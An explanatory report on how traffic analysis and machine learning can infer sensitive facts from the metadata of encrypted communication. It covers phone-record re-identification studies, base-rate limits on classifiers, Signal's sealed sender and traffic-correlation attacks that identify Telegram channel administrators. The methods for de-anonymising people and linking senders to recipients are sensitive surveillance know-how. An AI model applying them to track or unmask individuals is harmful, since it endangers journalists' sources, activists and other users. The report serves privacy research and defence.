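# Can end-to-end encryption still protect sensitive communication against machine-learning traffic analysis?

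## What encryption hides and what an observer still sees

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating devices can decrypt what they send each other. Signal and WhatsApp use it for messages and calls, so neither the network that carries a message nor the company that runs the service can read it. It does not hide that a message was sent, when it was sent, how large it was or, usually, who received it. These details are metadata, which is everything about a communication except its content. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from metadata without decrypting anything. Signals units did this in the First World War when they located and counted enemy radio transmissions that they could not read.

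Barman (2021) writes in *Analyzing and Protecting Communication Metadata*, a doctoral thesis from the Swiss university EPFL, that "virtually all" widespread systems, including Signal, WhatsApp, e-mail and VPNs, leak some metadata to the network. This gives a traffic analyst something to work with.

No public result of 2026 has broken the encryption in these messengers, but part of it is now under suspicion. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from a US government notice that the weak part is probably 256-bit elliptic curves, while Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thought the notice's wording left the question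 open. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, lists these curves as a long-time default in Signal and WhatsApp. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* notes that Signal already uses some post-quantum cryptography. The new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum algorithms. Traffic analysis does not require breaking the encryption, so it works even against a perfect cipher.

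### The path of one message

Suppose a hospital employee sends a reporter a forty-word message from a phone on home Wi-Fi. The messaging app encrypts the text with a key that only the two phones hold. It then adds the details the service needs to deliver the message, chiefly the reporter's account, and encrypts everything again for the trip to the service's server. This outer layer is called transport encryption and usually uses TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web pages.

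The employee's internet provider carries the packets, the small units into which networks divide data, but cannot open either layer of encryption. It knows which customer is sending because it bills that customer, and it can see that the packets are going to a server of the messaging company, along with each packet's size, time and direction. The outer layer hides the reporter's account from the provider. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi network, sometimes a café or an employer, sees much the same.

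The messaging service removes the outer layer of encryption because it needs the delivery information. It can then see the two accounts, the time, the approximate size and the network addresses of both phones, but not the forty words. Some services have redesigned delivery so that they see less of this, and services vary widely in how much they record.

A moment later, the reporter's internet provider sees packets of about the same size arrive from the messaging company. It knows which customer they are for, but it can't see who sent them. Neither provider alone can tell that the employee wrote to the reporter. An agency that watches both connections may be able to tell by matching times and sizes, without the messaging company's help.

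A phone company can observe the employee's communication in two ways. If the employee switches from Wi-Fi to mobile data, the phone company becomes the internet provider and also knows which mast the phone is using, and so roughly where the employee is. If the employee makes an ordinary call or sends an SMS instead of using the app, the phone company carries the communication itself and logs both numbers, the time and, for a call, the duration. It can also read the SMS, which has no end-to-end encryption. RCS, the successor to SMS, recently gained end-to-end encryption, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) report in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They add that the protection ends at the phone. Nobody can guarantee what happens to a message after it arrives, and AI features that send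 messages to a company's server for processing make it harder to say where the protection ends.

Many services use only the outer layer. Webmail, online banking and AI chatbots typically encrypt the connection between the user and the server, which has to read the content to process it. Unlike with end-to-end encryption, the company can therefore read the content, and so can anyone who hacks it or obtains the content through a court order. The internet provider sees almost the same thing in both cases, a stream of unreadable packets with visible sizes, times and directions, so researchers can try similar methods on messengers and chatbots.

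Rerouting traffic changes who can see where it comes from and where it goes. A VPN hides the destination from the internet provider but reveals it to the VPN company. Tor, an anonymity network, passes each connection through three relays so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination's. In both cases, an observer on the first leg can still see the timing and volume of packets.

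### Why length survives encryption

A ciphertext is usually only slightly longer than the text it encrypts. Decryption has to recover every possible message exactly, so the 2ⁿ different messages of n bits need at least 2ⁿ different ciphertexts, which can't all be shorter than n bits. Ciphertexts could be longer, but every extra byte uses bandwidth, so designers add as little as they can. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the common ciphers add 22 bytes to each unit of data: a 5-byte header, one byte for the type of content and a 16-byte tag that exposes tampering. A 200-byte message becomes 222 bytes, and a 2,000-byte message becomes 2,022. An observer who knows the protocol can subtract the added bytes to find the length of the original message.

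Compressing data before encrypting it can reveal more to an observer, because the size of the encrypted data then depends on the text's content as well as its length.

The remedy is padding, extra bytes that the recipient throws away. To hide length completely, a service would have to pad every message, even "OK", to the size of the largest video it allows. Barman's thesis offers a compromise, a padding function called Padmé, which still reveals a little about the size. Encrypted files can also reveal more than their length. A file in the PGP format, an old standard for e-mail and documents, typically lists the public keys it was encrypted for, which amounts to a list of intended readers.

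### Records and patterns

The metadata in the hospital example comes in two forms, which require different kinds of access. One form is communication records, which log who contacted whom, when and for how long. Phone companies need them for billing, and messaging services vary in how much they keep. The records are compact and can last for years, and an authority can demand them later, even for people nobody suspected at the time.

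Traffic patterns are the sizes, timings and directions of packets. Hardly anyone stores them in full because the volume is enormous, so an observer normally has to be recording the right connection at the right moment. But they contain much finer detail than a call record, which might show that two people spoke for nine minutes. In studies that Barman reviews, researchers used the packets of encrypted internet calls to identify the language of the conversation and some of its sentences.

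The best-known reason to take records seriously is the NSA's mass collection of them, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Barman quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the agency: "If you have enough metadata, you don't really need content." Baker was in a position to know, but he was summarizing as a lawyer and gave no error rate. Plausible examples are also easier to find than measurements for traffic patterns. In *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security*, Cherubin (2026) describes an observer who watches a messaging app's encrypted traffic, notices large bursts late at night, and gradually infers the user's sleep, social habits and perhaps closest friends. This illustrates what might be possible, but Cherubin does not test it.

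Barman tested whether someone listening to the encrypted Bluetooth traffic between phones and wearable devices, such as smartwatches, fitness trackers and blood-pressure monitors, could identify the device, the application and the user's action. The traffic leaked sensitive information to an observer who only listened. The usual defences hampered that observer only moderately and had a high overhead. The observer in this case is someone within radio range rather than a provider or a state.

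Observers also differ in what they can do and which connections they can see. A passive observer only records traffic, while an active one can delay, drop or insert packets and watch how the connection reacts, which can reveal more but risks discovery. An internet provider sees one end of a very large number of connections, and a state agency with access to several networks may see both ends of some.

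### How a traffic classifier works

A classifier is a program that takes an observation and returns a label. In traffic analysis the observation is a recording of encrypted packets, and the label is whatever the observer wants to know, such as which web page someone opened. Cherubin, a researcher at Microsoft, describes the problem as a guessing game with a secret *s* and an observation *o*. The observer first needs examples in which both are known. For web pages these are easy to get, because the observer can visit the pages and record the traffic without involving the eventual target.

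The analyst then trains a program to find the rule *f* that mislabels the fewest examples in the training set, meaning those for which *f(o)* ≠ *s*. In a neural network, the rule consists of many adjustable numbers. The program guesses a label for each example, compares it with the known label, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole set many times. Finally, the analyst tests the rule on recordings held back from training, since a rule that has only memorised its examples is useless on new traffic.

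Cherubin uses a well-known set of Tor recordings that contains 1,000 loads of each of 95 websites. Random guessing among those sites would be right about 1% of the time. Cherubin reports that attacks that identify websites from their encrypted traffic have improved over the past fifteen years to almost 100% accuracy in laboratory conditions.

Older statistical methods followed the same outline. The analyst chose a few quantities by hand, such as the total number of bytes or the gaps between packets, and estimated how each one varied from page to page. This works when the analyst knows which quantities matter. A neural network can take in the raw sequence of packets and learn useful combinations during training, including ones too faint or complex for a person to pick out. No method can distinguish between two pages that produce identical traffic, and padding works by making the traffic from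 different pages more alike.

A classifier can also return a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. Cherubin does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that lets the user choose in advance how often the set may omit the correct label. On the Tor recordings, traffic from sites outside the list of 95 tended to produce an empty set, except when the permitted rate of misses was very low. The guarantee holds on average, not for any individual case, and it assumes that new traffic resembles the training traffic. It covers only missed answers, so it does not limit how often an innocent page load receives a label.

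That last assumption is a general weakness of the laboratory results. Researchers have often collected their recordings on a single machine, with one browser, over a short period, while real users have different devices and real websites change. Cherubin says it is unclear whether website recognition works in real-world settings, and cites measurements suggesting that it may succeed only in special conditions, such as when the observer targets a small number of people or pages. Changing websites explain only part of this.

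### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an observer uses a classifier to pick out visits to certain pages from all the traffic that passes. The base rate is the share of all observed events that are such visits. Recall is the share of such visits that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are such visits, and it is the figure that matters to anyone who has to act on a flag or whose traffic is flagged.

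Take 1,000,000 page loads, of which 1,000 are of interest, so that the base rate is 0.1%. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 loads that the observer wants. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which is 4,995. Of 5,895 flags in all, 900 are right, and precision is about 15%. Yet this classifier labels 99.5% of all page loads correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure here.)

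The general formula is the same calculation in shares instead of counts:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall and the false-positive rate held at the values in the example, precision depends on the base rate as follows.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 95.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 64.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15.3% |
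| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% |

When the pages of interest are rare, better recall hardly helps. If the classifier in the example caught every load of those pages, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. A study that reports recall without a false-positive rate, or a false-positive rate without a realistic base rate, therefore does not show whether the method would be useful outside the laboratory. The Tor recordings contain 95,000 loads of listed websites and 40,716 loads of other sites, so the listed sites make up 70% of the total. Hardly any real population of users would spend that share of its browsing on the pages an observer is looking for. At that base rate, 99.8% of the example classifier's flags would be correct.

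A classifier with 15% precision can still do harm. It reduces a million page loads to fewer than six thousand, of which about one in seven is correctly flagged. An agency with other sources of information could use these as leads, though they would be a poor basis for an arrest. The observer can also raise the base rate by narrowing the search. For an employer who already suspects that one of ten people is contacting a reporter, the base rate is near the top of the table.

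If a user loads the same page twice and the classifier flags it both times, applying the formula again with 15% as the new base rate gives a precision of 97%, provided the errors on the two visits are independent. They seldom are, because an innocent page whose traffic resembles that of a sought page will probably set off the classifier on both visits.

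## Telephone records: re-identifying people from who called whom

After Snowden's disclosures, US officials defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. President Obama said "there are no names" in the database, only numbers. Senator Dianne Feinstein told reporters "this is just metadata", meaning it was less sensitive than what people say on the phone.

Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler of Stanford University tested both claims. They asked volunteers to install MetaPhone, an Android app that sent the researchers each volunteer's call and text logs and some details from Facebook. They published early results online, and the full study with John Mitchell in 2016. It covered 823 adults, 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts (Akpan, 2016, *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata*). The logs held phone numbers, times, call durations and text lengths, but no content.

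### Putting names to numbers

For *MetaPhone*, in December 2013, Mayer and Mutchler looked up 5,000 random numbers from the volunteers' logs in three free directories (Yelp, Google Places and Facebook) and matched 27.1% of them to a name. They then searched Google for each of 100 numbers and found 60 names in under an hour. The three directories brought the total to 73, and a cheap people-search service brought it to 91. In the 2016 study, the free directories matched 32% of 30,000 numbers. A paid search costing $19.95, plus 70 minutes on Google, raised the share to 82%, according to Akpan.

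These percentages refer to the phone numbers in the logs. The Daily Dot's *It's trivially easy to identify you based on records of your calls* wrongly reports that the researchers identified most of the 823 volunteers. Many of the logged numbers belonged to businesses, which want people to find their numbers, so the rate for private mobile phones alone was probably lower.

A government has better ways to find the name behind a phone number than a web search. Judge Richard Leon, who ruled against the NSA programme in December 2013, pointed out that the FBI could get the name from the phone company with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. The missing names were never much of an obstacle for the state, so the Stanford result matters more for others who might get hold of the records.

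The manual searches took up to an hour per hundred numbers, which kept the samples small. AI agents can now run such searches unattended, so labour is less of a limit than it was in 2013. For *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), testers with access to Google's Gemini model tried to identify people from anonymised web searches. The test's design would also suit phone records, because it logs the time and computing used and counts everyone the testers tried to identify, including people for whom they found no match. CyberInsider's *LLMs can break online pseudonymity and identify users across platforms* describes research in which language models linked pseudonymous accounts through what their owners had written. Call logs contain no such text, so this success may not carry over to them.

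### What the calls give away

In a 2014 report on the first 546 participants, Mayer and Mutchler looked at whom people had called. The participants had been in touch with 33,688 different numbers, and the researchers identified 18% of them from Yelp and Google Places. Of the participants, 57% had at least one call with a health service, 40% with a financial service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a religious organisation. (Akpan's article gives the first two figures as shares of calls, which is a mistake.)

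"Health service" is a broad category. Of the participants, 18% called dentists, 8% mental health and family services, 6% sexual and reproductive health services, and 1% cancer care. The true shares are probably higher, because most of the numbers remained unidentified. But people also call clinics for relatives or for work, and the table counts calls without measuring how often guesses about the caller would be correct.

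The researchers could check their guesses about religion for 15 participants, who had both stated their religious status on Facebook and been in phone contact with a religious organisation. They guessed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations that person called most, and were right for 11 of the 15, or 73%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. The researchers report no comparison with guessing the most common religion every time, which might have done nearly as well.

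Combinations of calls were more revealing. One participant had long conversations with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and made short calls to a reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop that specialises in AR semiautomatic rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed from public sources that the first participant had a heart condition and the second owned an AR rifle. A third participant had a long early-morning call with a sister, called a Planned Parenthood clinic several times two days later, and called it again over the following weeks. The researchers chose not to contact this person, so what the calls suggest remains unconfirmed. These hand-picked cases show that such inferences are possible, but not how often an analyst who made them routinely would be right.

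Relationships were easier to measure. In an early test, Mayer and Mutchler trained a classifier on participants who gave a relationship status on Facebook. It could identify about six in ten of those with a partner while mislabelling relatively few single people, or more than eight in ten at a setting that mislabelled one single person in three. If half of a population had a partner, a classifier that identified 80% of them and mislabelled 33% of single people would be right about roughly 71% of the people it flagged, compared with 50% if it flagged everybody. Identifying the partner's number was simpler, since it was usually the one the participant called or texted most. In the 2016 study, choosing the most-called number was right 80% of the time, and choosing the most-texted number was right 76% of the time.

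The researchers also inferred where people lived, although the logs contained no locations. They identified the businesses each participant had called, assumed that most were near home, and used the middle of the largest cluster as the estimated home location. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that this estimate matched the city on the participant's Facebook profile in 57% of cases.

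All these results come from Android users who had heard about a privacy study and volunteered their logs. The researchers call the data "small and unrepresentative" in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), so the exact percentages may not hold for the general population. Most of the methods were crude, though, and a phone company or an agency has years of records on millions of people.

### How many people one query reaches

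NSA analysts could search outward from a suspect's number. The people the suspect had called or texted were one hop away, and those people's contacts were two hops away. The rules originally allowed three hops and later two. *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (Stanford University, 2016) reports a study's estimate that two hops from a single phone would reach about 25,000 people.

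That is far more than simple arithmetic suggests. If everyone had *d* contacts and no two people shared any, *h* hops would reach

1 + d + d² + … + dʰ

people, counting the suspect. With 40 contacts each, a number often used in the debate, two hops would reach 1,641. Real phone networks are much less even. Some numbers have thousands of callers, and anyone who follows calls from person to person soon runs into one of them.

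The extreme case is a number shared by all of a company's customers. The national security blog emptywheel quotes the researchers' finding that T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5% of their participants. T-Mobile had over 45 million US subscribers at the time, so two hops through voicemail could reach tens of millions of people. The study's two-hop estimate of 25,000 people excludes such national hubs. Its three-hop estimate is about 20 million.

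The researchers had the participants' logs but not those of the people at the other end, so they had to extrapolate. An early *MetaPhone* (2013) post acknowledges that its map of calls does not accurately reflect three-hop paths. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Officials replied that an analyst did not necessarily read every record a search could reach. According to PBS, only 22 people at the NSA could approve searches, and the agency told a presidential review board that it queried the database 288 times in 2012. Even this few queries could expose many people, since the three-hop rule still applied in 2012 and one query could open the records of millions.

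### Recognising a person by habit alone

The Stanford methods need real phone numbers. Companies that share call records for research, or keep them for a long time, often replace each number with a random code that nobody can look up in a directory, and change the codes every few weeks. Under EU and Californian law, properly anonymised data no longer counts as personal data, so a company can share or sell it without asking its customers.

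Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether calling habits can identify people in coded records. They used 35 weeks of records from 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier. Their hypothetical attacker has everyone's coded records from the first 15 weeks, plus one later week of records known to belong to a particular person, the target. The attacker tries to work out which of the 43,606 subscribers in the coded records is the target.

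The method first describes each person's week in numbers, such as how many people they called or texted, how often, how much time passed between calls, and how evenly they spread their calls among their contacts. It can do the same for each contact if the attacker also has the contacts' records. A neural network then combines these measurements into a profile, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with many dimensions.

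The positions are arbitrary before training. During training, the network receives three profiles at a time, two from different weeks of the same person's life and one from somebody else. The same person's two profiles should be closer to each other than to the stranger's by a set margin. If they aren't, the training program adjusts the network slightly. After many repetitions, weeks with similar habits lie close together. To find the target, the attacker places the known week on the map and picks the nearest of the 43,606 older profiles.

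| Attacker's records of the target | Right person ranked first | In top 10 | In top 100 | Ranked first after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts only | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 5.8% |
| Contacts' contacts as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 24.3% |

The first three columns are for a gap of one week between the old records and the known week. A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time. Going one hop further out raised the success rate only from 52.4% to 56.7%, while using 16 weeks of the target's records instead of one raised it to 66.0%. The network did noticeably worse in weeks with a national holiday, which fits the idea that it had learned people's routines. People who called and texted a lot, and spread their calls evenly among their contacts, were easier to find. Call length made no measurable difference.

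Much of this success is due to the neural network. When Creţu and colleagues ran an older attack from 2014 on the same records, it put the right person first only 0.3% of the time. They also tested how well each method could tell whether two profiles belong to the same person. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the new method recognised 99% of the true pairs and the old one 36%. But 5% of 43,605 strangers is about 2,180 false matches for every target, so the share ranked first is the better measure of what an attacker could achieve.

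The attacker in this study needs the call records of the target's contacts to reach 52.4%. A phone company or a government agency might have those records. Someone who has only broken into the target's phone sees just the direct contacts, so the relevant figure is 14.7%.

The target is also always in the data tested, but in practice an attacker may not know whether the target is there. Some profile will be nearest even if the target is missing. If only one target in ten were a customer of the carrier, about 5% of the nearest matches would be correct. The attacker could reject matches that are not close enough, but would lose some correct ones too.

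### From thousands of people to millions

The more people a dataset contains, the more likely it is that a stranger's habits resemble the target's. The rankings in the table show roughly how much this matters. Suppose the attacker had to search only a random hundredth of the carrier's 43,606 subscribers, about 436 people including the target. A target who ranked tenth in the full data has nine strangers ahead, and the chance that none of them is in the smaller group is 0.99⁹, or 91%. For a target who ranked hundredth, it is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Using these as the worst cases for ranks 2 to 10 and 11 to 100, the attack would find at least 80% of targets, compared with 52% in the full data.

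The rankings can't be used to predict what would happen at a carrier with 100 million customers. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) derive a formula with two adjustable parameters for the share of people that a method identifies correctly. Researchers can use it to forecast performance at a larger scale. They note that identification always gets harder as the pool grows, and that researchers often test methods on small pools. This is one reason why systems that do well in the laboratory can fail in practice.

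How quickly the success rate falls as the population grows depends on how much people differ. It would collapse if everyone's habits were about equally distinctive, but very unusual people remain easy to find in almost any crowd. The evidence so far points to a slow decline. Creţu and colleagues report one in their data, and Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found the same in three months of location records. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye is an author of all three papers, so an independent test on a large carrier's call records would be useful.

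A newer method uses no contact data. In *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) matched accounts on different online marketplaces by their bursts of activity. Across 500 marketplaces with more than 250,000 daily traders, the method reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that a true pair of accounts scored higher than a false pair 78% of the time. Among 250,000 candidates, tens of thousands of wrong ones would typically score higher than the right one. At this level of performance, timing alone can shorten a list of suspects but would seldom identify anyone.

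### Content and metadata in law

US law protects what people say on the phone much more strongly than the record of whom they called. The police usually need a warrant to listen to a call. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that they don't need one to learn which numbers someone dials, because the caller has given those numbers to the phone company. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records relied on this distinction. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and weeks later Congress ended it with the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies now keep the records and the agency has to request them.

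In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. It called the decision narrow and left the rule on dialled numbers in place. The Stanford result makes this distinction between location history and dialled numbers look weaker, because the researchers worked out many participants' home cities from dialled numbers alone.

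In *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) object that the line between content and metadata is unclear. For example, an IP address is metadata to an e-mail program but data to a router. They also doubt that machine learning can pick out terrorists from bulk records, because there are few known terrorists to train on and they differ greatly, especially those who act alone. Terrorists are also so rare in the population that even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. Finding them is a much harder task than those in the Stanford study, where the researchers had already chosen the person and only wanted to know more about them.

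Defenders of bulk collection can answer that an agency doesn't know in advance whose records it will need. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who served on a National Academy of Sciences panel on the question, told Akpan that the panel had found no real technical substitute. But this is an argument that the records are useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they reveal little. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata."

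No study described here compared how much analysts could learn from the content and from the records of the same calls. A single call record is usually less sensitive than the conversation, but months of records can reveal an illness or a relationship that nobody mentioned on the phone, and a computer can search them far more easily than it could search recordings in 2013. The evidence supports stronger protection for long runs of records than for a single dialled number. *Carpenter* makes roughly the same distinction for location data.

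Under European law, the question is instead whether the records are anonymous. Regulators there have said that data is not anonymous if someone can link two records about the same person. Creţu and colleagues did this for about half of the subscribers, so they argue that changing the codes every few weeks is probably not enough to make the records anonymous, though the courts would have the final say.

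### Stolen call records

Legal limits on access to phone records do not prevent theft. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers from a cloud service. The records covered May to October 2022, and for a small number of customers also 2 January 2023. They listed the numbers each customer had been in contact with, how many times, and the total length of the calls per day or month. Some also included phone mast identifiers, which give a rough location. The hackers did not get customers' names, or the content or time of individual calls and texts.

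The files contained real phone numbers, so finding a particular person in them would not require a neural network. Anyone with the files and a reporter's number could list the AT&T customers who had been in touch with the reporter during those six months. AT&T acknowledged that public online tools can often connect a number to a name.

In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The following month, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. Doing so also keeps their calls out of the phone company's records, though the messaging service may keep its own.

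## Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram: what message traffic and delivery receipts reveal

Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram all route messages through their own servers, which need at least the destination of each message to deliver it. The services differ greatly in what other information they can access and what they store.

### What each company sees and keeps

Telegram can see more than Signal or WhatsApp because its ordinary chats, groups and channels have only transport encryption, and it stores them on its servers so that users can open them on any device. Only "secret chats" between two people are end-to-end encrypted, and users have to choose to start one. Telegram's privacy policy also allows it to keep users' IP addresses and device details for up to 12 months.

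WhatsApp says it does not routinely log who messages whom, though it can start doing so for a particular account under a legal order. It holds phone numbers, profile details, group memberships and IP addresses, as well as the address books of users who allow it.

Signal says it can link an account's phone number to only two dates, when the user created the account and when they last connected. It stores profile names and group memberships encrypted with keys that its servers don't have.

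These are the companies' own descriptions. Outsiders can inspect the apps but can't see what a server records, so a company's promise not to keep data is weaker than a design in which the server never has it.

Google and Apple may also see some message traffic, because many apps rely on them to wake the phone when a message arrives. *An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (Karyotakis, Proestakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 21 secure messaging apps by Samarin and colleagues. More than half of the apps leaked personal data, such as user identifiers or message content, to Google through its notification service.

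Having an account is itself metadata. Messaging apps tell users which of their contacts have joined, so the company's servers must confirm whether a phone number is registered. Gegenhuber (2026), in the University of Vienna doctoral thesis *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure*, reports that weaknesses in WhatsApp exposed roughly 3.5 billion registered numbers this way. Being on such a list could be dangerous in a country that bans WhatsApp.

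### Signal's sealed sender

Since 2018, Signal has used a feature called sealed sender to try to stop its own servers from learning who sends a message. The sender's phone regularly obtains a short-lived certificate from Signal that confirms the sender's identity. It puts the certificate inside the encrypted message, where only the recipient can read it, and sends the message without logging in. To keep out spam, the server requires a token derived from a key that Signal users share with their contacts. The token proves that the sender knows the recipient without revealing who the sender is. Messages to people who have not shared that key with the sender normally still identify the sender to the server.

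When Signal announced the feature, it acknowledged that the server still sees when a message arrives and the network address it comes from. The company said it was still working to make it harder for anyone to use this information to link senders and recipients.

*Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (2021), by Ian Martiny and colleagues, describes a more basic weakness. When a message reaches a phone, the phone automatically sends back a delivery receipt. Signal hides the sender's identity from its server, but the server must deliver the receipt to the sender's account a moment later. Many other accounts also receive something in that moment, but only the sender's does so after every message, so whoever runs the server can identify the sender by comparing several messages.

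Suppose a service has a million users, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving something just after any given message. After one message, about 10,000 accounts could belong to the sender. After two, about 100 other accounts would have received something both times, and after three, only about one would have received something all three times. Real users' activity is less random than this, but in the researchers' simulations five messages could be enough to link two people. A VPN would not help, because the method follows accounts rather than network addresses. The method requires access to the traffic data available to Signal's servers, so the concern is a compromised or coerced server rather than an outsider.

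Sealed sender makes no difference to an internet provider, which could never read the sender's name on the message anyway.

### Matching a person to a Telegram channel

A Telegram channel is a feed in which administrators post messages and subscribers read them. *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network observer without the company's records or keys could identify a particular channel's administrators or subscribers. The question mattered in Iran, where Telegram was hugely popular and the authorities had arrested channel administrators.

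An observer who monitors people's encrypted traffic can join a public channel, note when each message appears and how large it is, and look for the same pattern in that traffic. An administrator's phone sends a burst of packets shortly before a message appears in the channel, and a subscriber's phone receives one shortly afterwards. A single matching burst is weak evidence, because many people send a photograph at any given moment, but a series of bursts with matching sizes and times is much harder to explain as coincidence.

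The researchers first recorded 1,000 random public channels for a day each, collecting about 42,600 messages. Nearly half were photographs and 29% were text. Videos made up 15% of the messages but 95% of the data. The gaps between messages closely followed an exponential distribution, the pattern expected when messages arrive independently of one another. The researchers used these statistics to design their tests and to generate 10,000 artificial channels, on which the methods performed about as well as on real ones.

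The simpler of the two methods counts matches. If the channel posts *n* messages and *k* of them have a counterpart in the user's traffic, the program flags the user when *k/n* exceeds a chosen threshold. The chance of a match with any one message was about 0.2% for an unrelated user and 92.1% for someone connected to the channel over a fairly slow line. The second figure falls short of 100% because two messages sometimes merge into one burst.

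These two numbers explain why watching for longer helps so much. Take four messages and flag anyone who matches at least three. If matches are independent, the program finds a person who belongs to the channel with a probability of

0.921⁴ + 4 × 0.921³ × 0.079 ≈ 97%

and flags an unrelated person with a probability of

0.002⁴ + 4 × 0.002³ × 0.998 ≈ 0.000003%.

Real conditions are less favourable. A channel with 130 messages a day averages only one or two every 15 minutes, and unrelated people tend to be active at the same times of day.

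For the main experiment, the researchers connected their own Telegram client to 500 channels popular with Iranian users, one at a time, and tried to identify each channel from the client's encrypted traffic. Their more accurate method compares the overall shape of the client's traffic with that of the channel's. With 15 minutes of traffic, it identified a channel's administrator 94% of the time (the paper calls this accuracy, but it is recall), with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With an hour of traffic, the false-positive rate fell to about 5 in 100,000.

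### The same error rates among a million users

Suppose an agency monitors a million Telegram users to find one administrator. After 15 minutes, it has probably flagged the right person along with about 1,000 innocent ones. After an hour, about 50 innocent people remain. The agency could investigate a list that short by other means, but any one person on it is very probably innocent.

Subscribers are easier to find because there are more of them. The table assumes that recall stays at 94% and that every subscriber uses the channel while the agency is watching.

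| Subscribers among a million monitored users | Precision after 15 minutes | Precision after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 99.5% |

The researchers suggest a quick look at everyone, then a longer look at those it flags, which saves computing power. This option makes the 15-minute figures less reassuring, because an agency with access to the network can keep watching. Repeated observation helps more here than with web pages, because two strangers whose messages happen to coincide for an hour will seldom coincide for another.

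The assumption that subscribers are using the channel is strong. Someone who has a different chat open receives only small notifications about new messages in the channel, so the observer must wait until they open the channel or post in it. Bahramali and colleagues acknowledge this, but their test client belonged to only one channel at a time, and they tested no real users, for ethical reasons. Real phones run other apps and move between networks, so 94% is better read as performance under good conditions.

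The methods also depend on large messages, because they detect bursts of full-size packets and ignore small scattered ones, most of which are notifications and other background traffic. A photograph of a document would produce a detectable burst, but the hospital employee's forty-word message might not.

### Signal and WhatsApp in the same experiment

In 2020, Signal and WhatsApp had few public channels like Telegram's that researchers could join, so Bahramali and colleagues created one private group on each. They sent messages there with the same timing and sizes as real Telegram messages and got results comparable to those on Telegram. None of the three services disguised its traffic, and the same messages produced similar bursts of traffic on all of them.

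This shows that neither app's encryption conceals the pattern, but not how easily an observer could recognise a real Signal group, whose members may send mostly short texts and answer each other within seconds. The observer would also need to learn the group's pattern, either from a member's account or by monitoring a known member. A small group whose members trust one another is therefore safer than a public channel, until an adversary gains access to a member's phone or account.

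More recent measurements show that the apps differ in how much data they send when nobody is using them. Karyotakis and colleagues ran Signal, Telegram and Facebook Messenger on Android, ten times in each of four scenarios. Signal was the least active on the network, while Messenger kept communicating in the background. A quiet app reveals less to its maker and to third parties. But it may also produce less background traffic to mask a real message, though the researchers did not test this.

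### Why simple statistics beat a neural network

Both methods used on Telegram are statistical tests that need very little computing. The researchers compared the one that counts matches with a neural network adapted from DeepCorr, which some of them had helped build to match connections in Tor. The results below are for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Traffic observed | Statistical test | Neural network |
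|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 88% |
| 3 minutes | 92% | 45% |

Bahramali and colleagues attribute the gap to the traffic itself. Messages are rare and their delays in transit are small and regular, so a simple model describes them well. A neural network is useful where the disturbances are irregular and nobody can specify a good model in advance, as in Tor.

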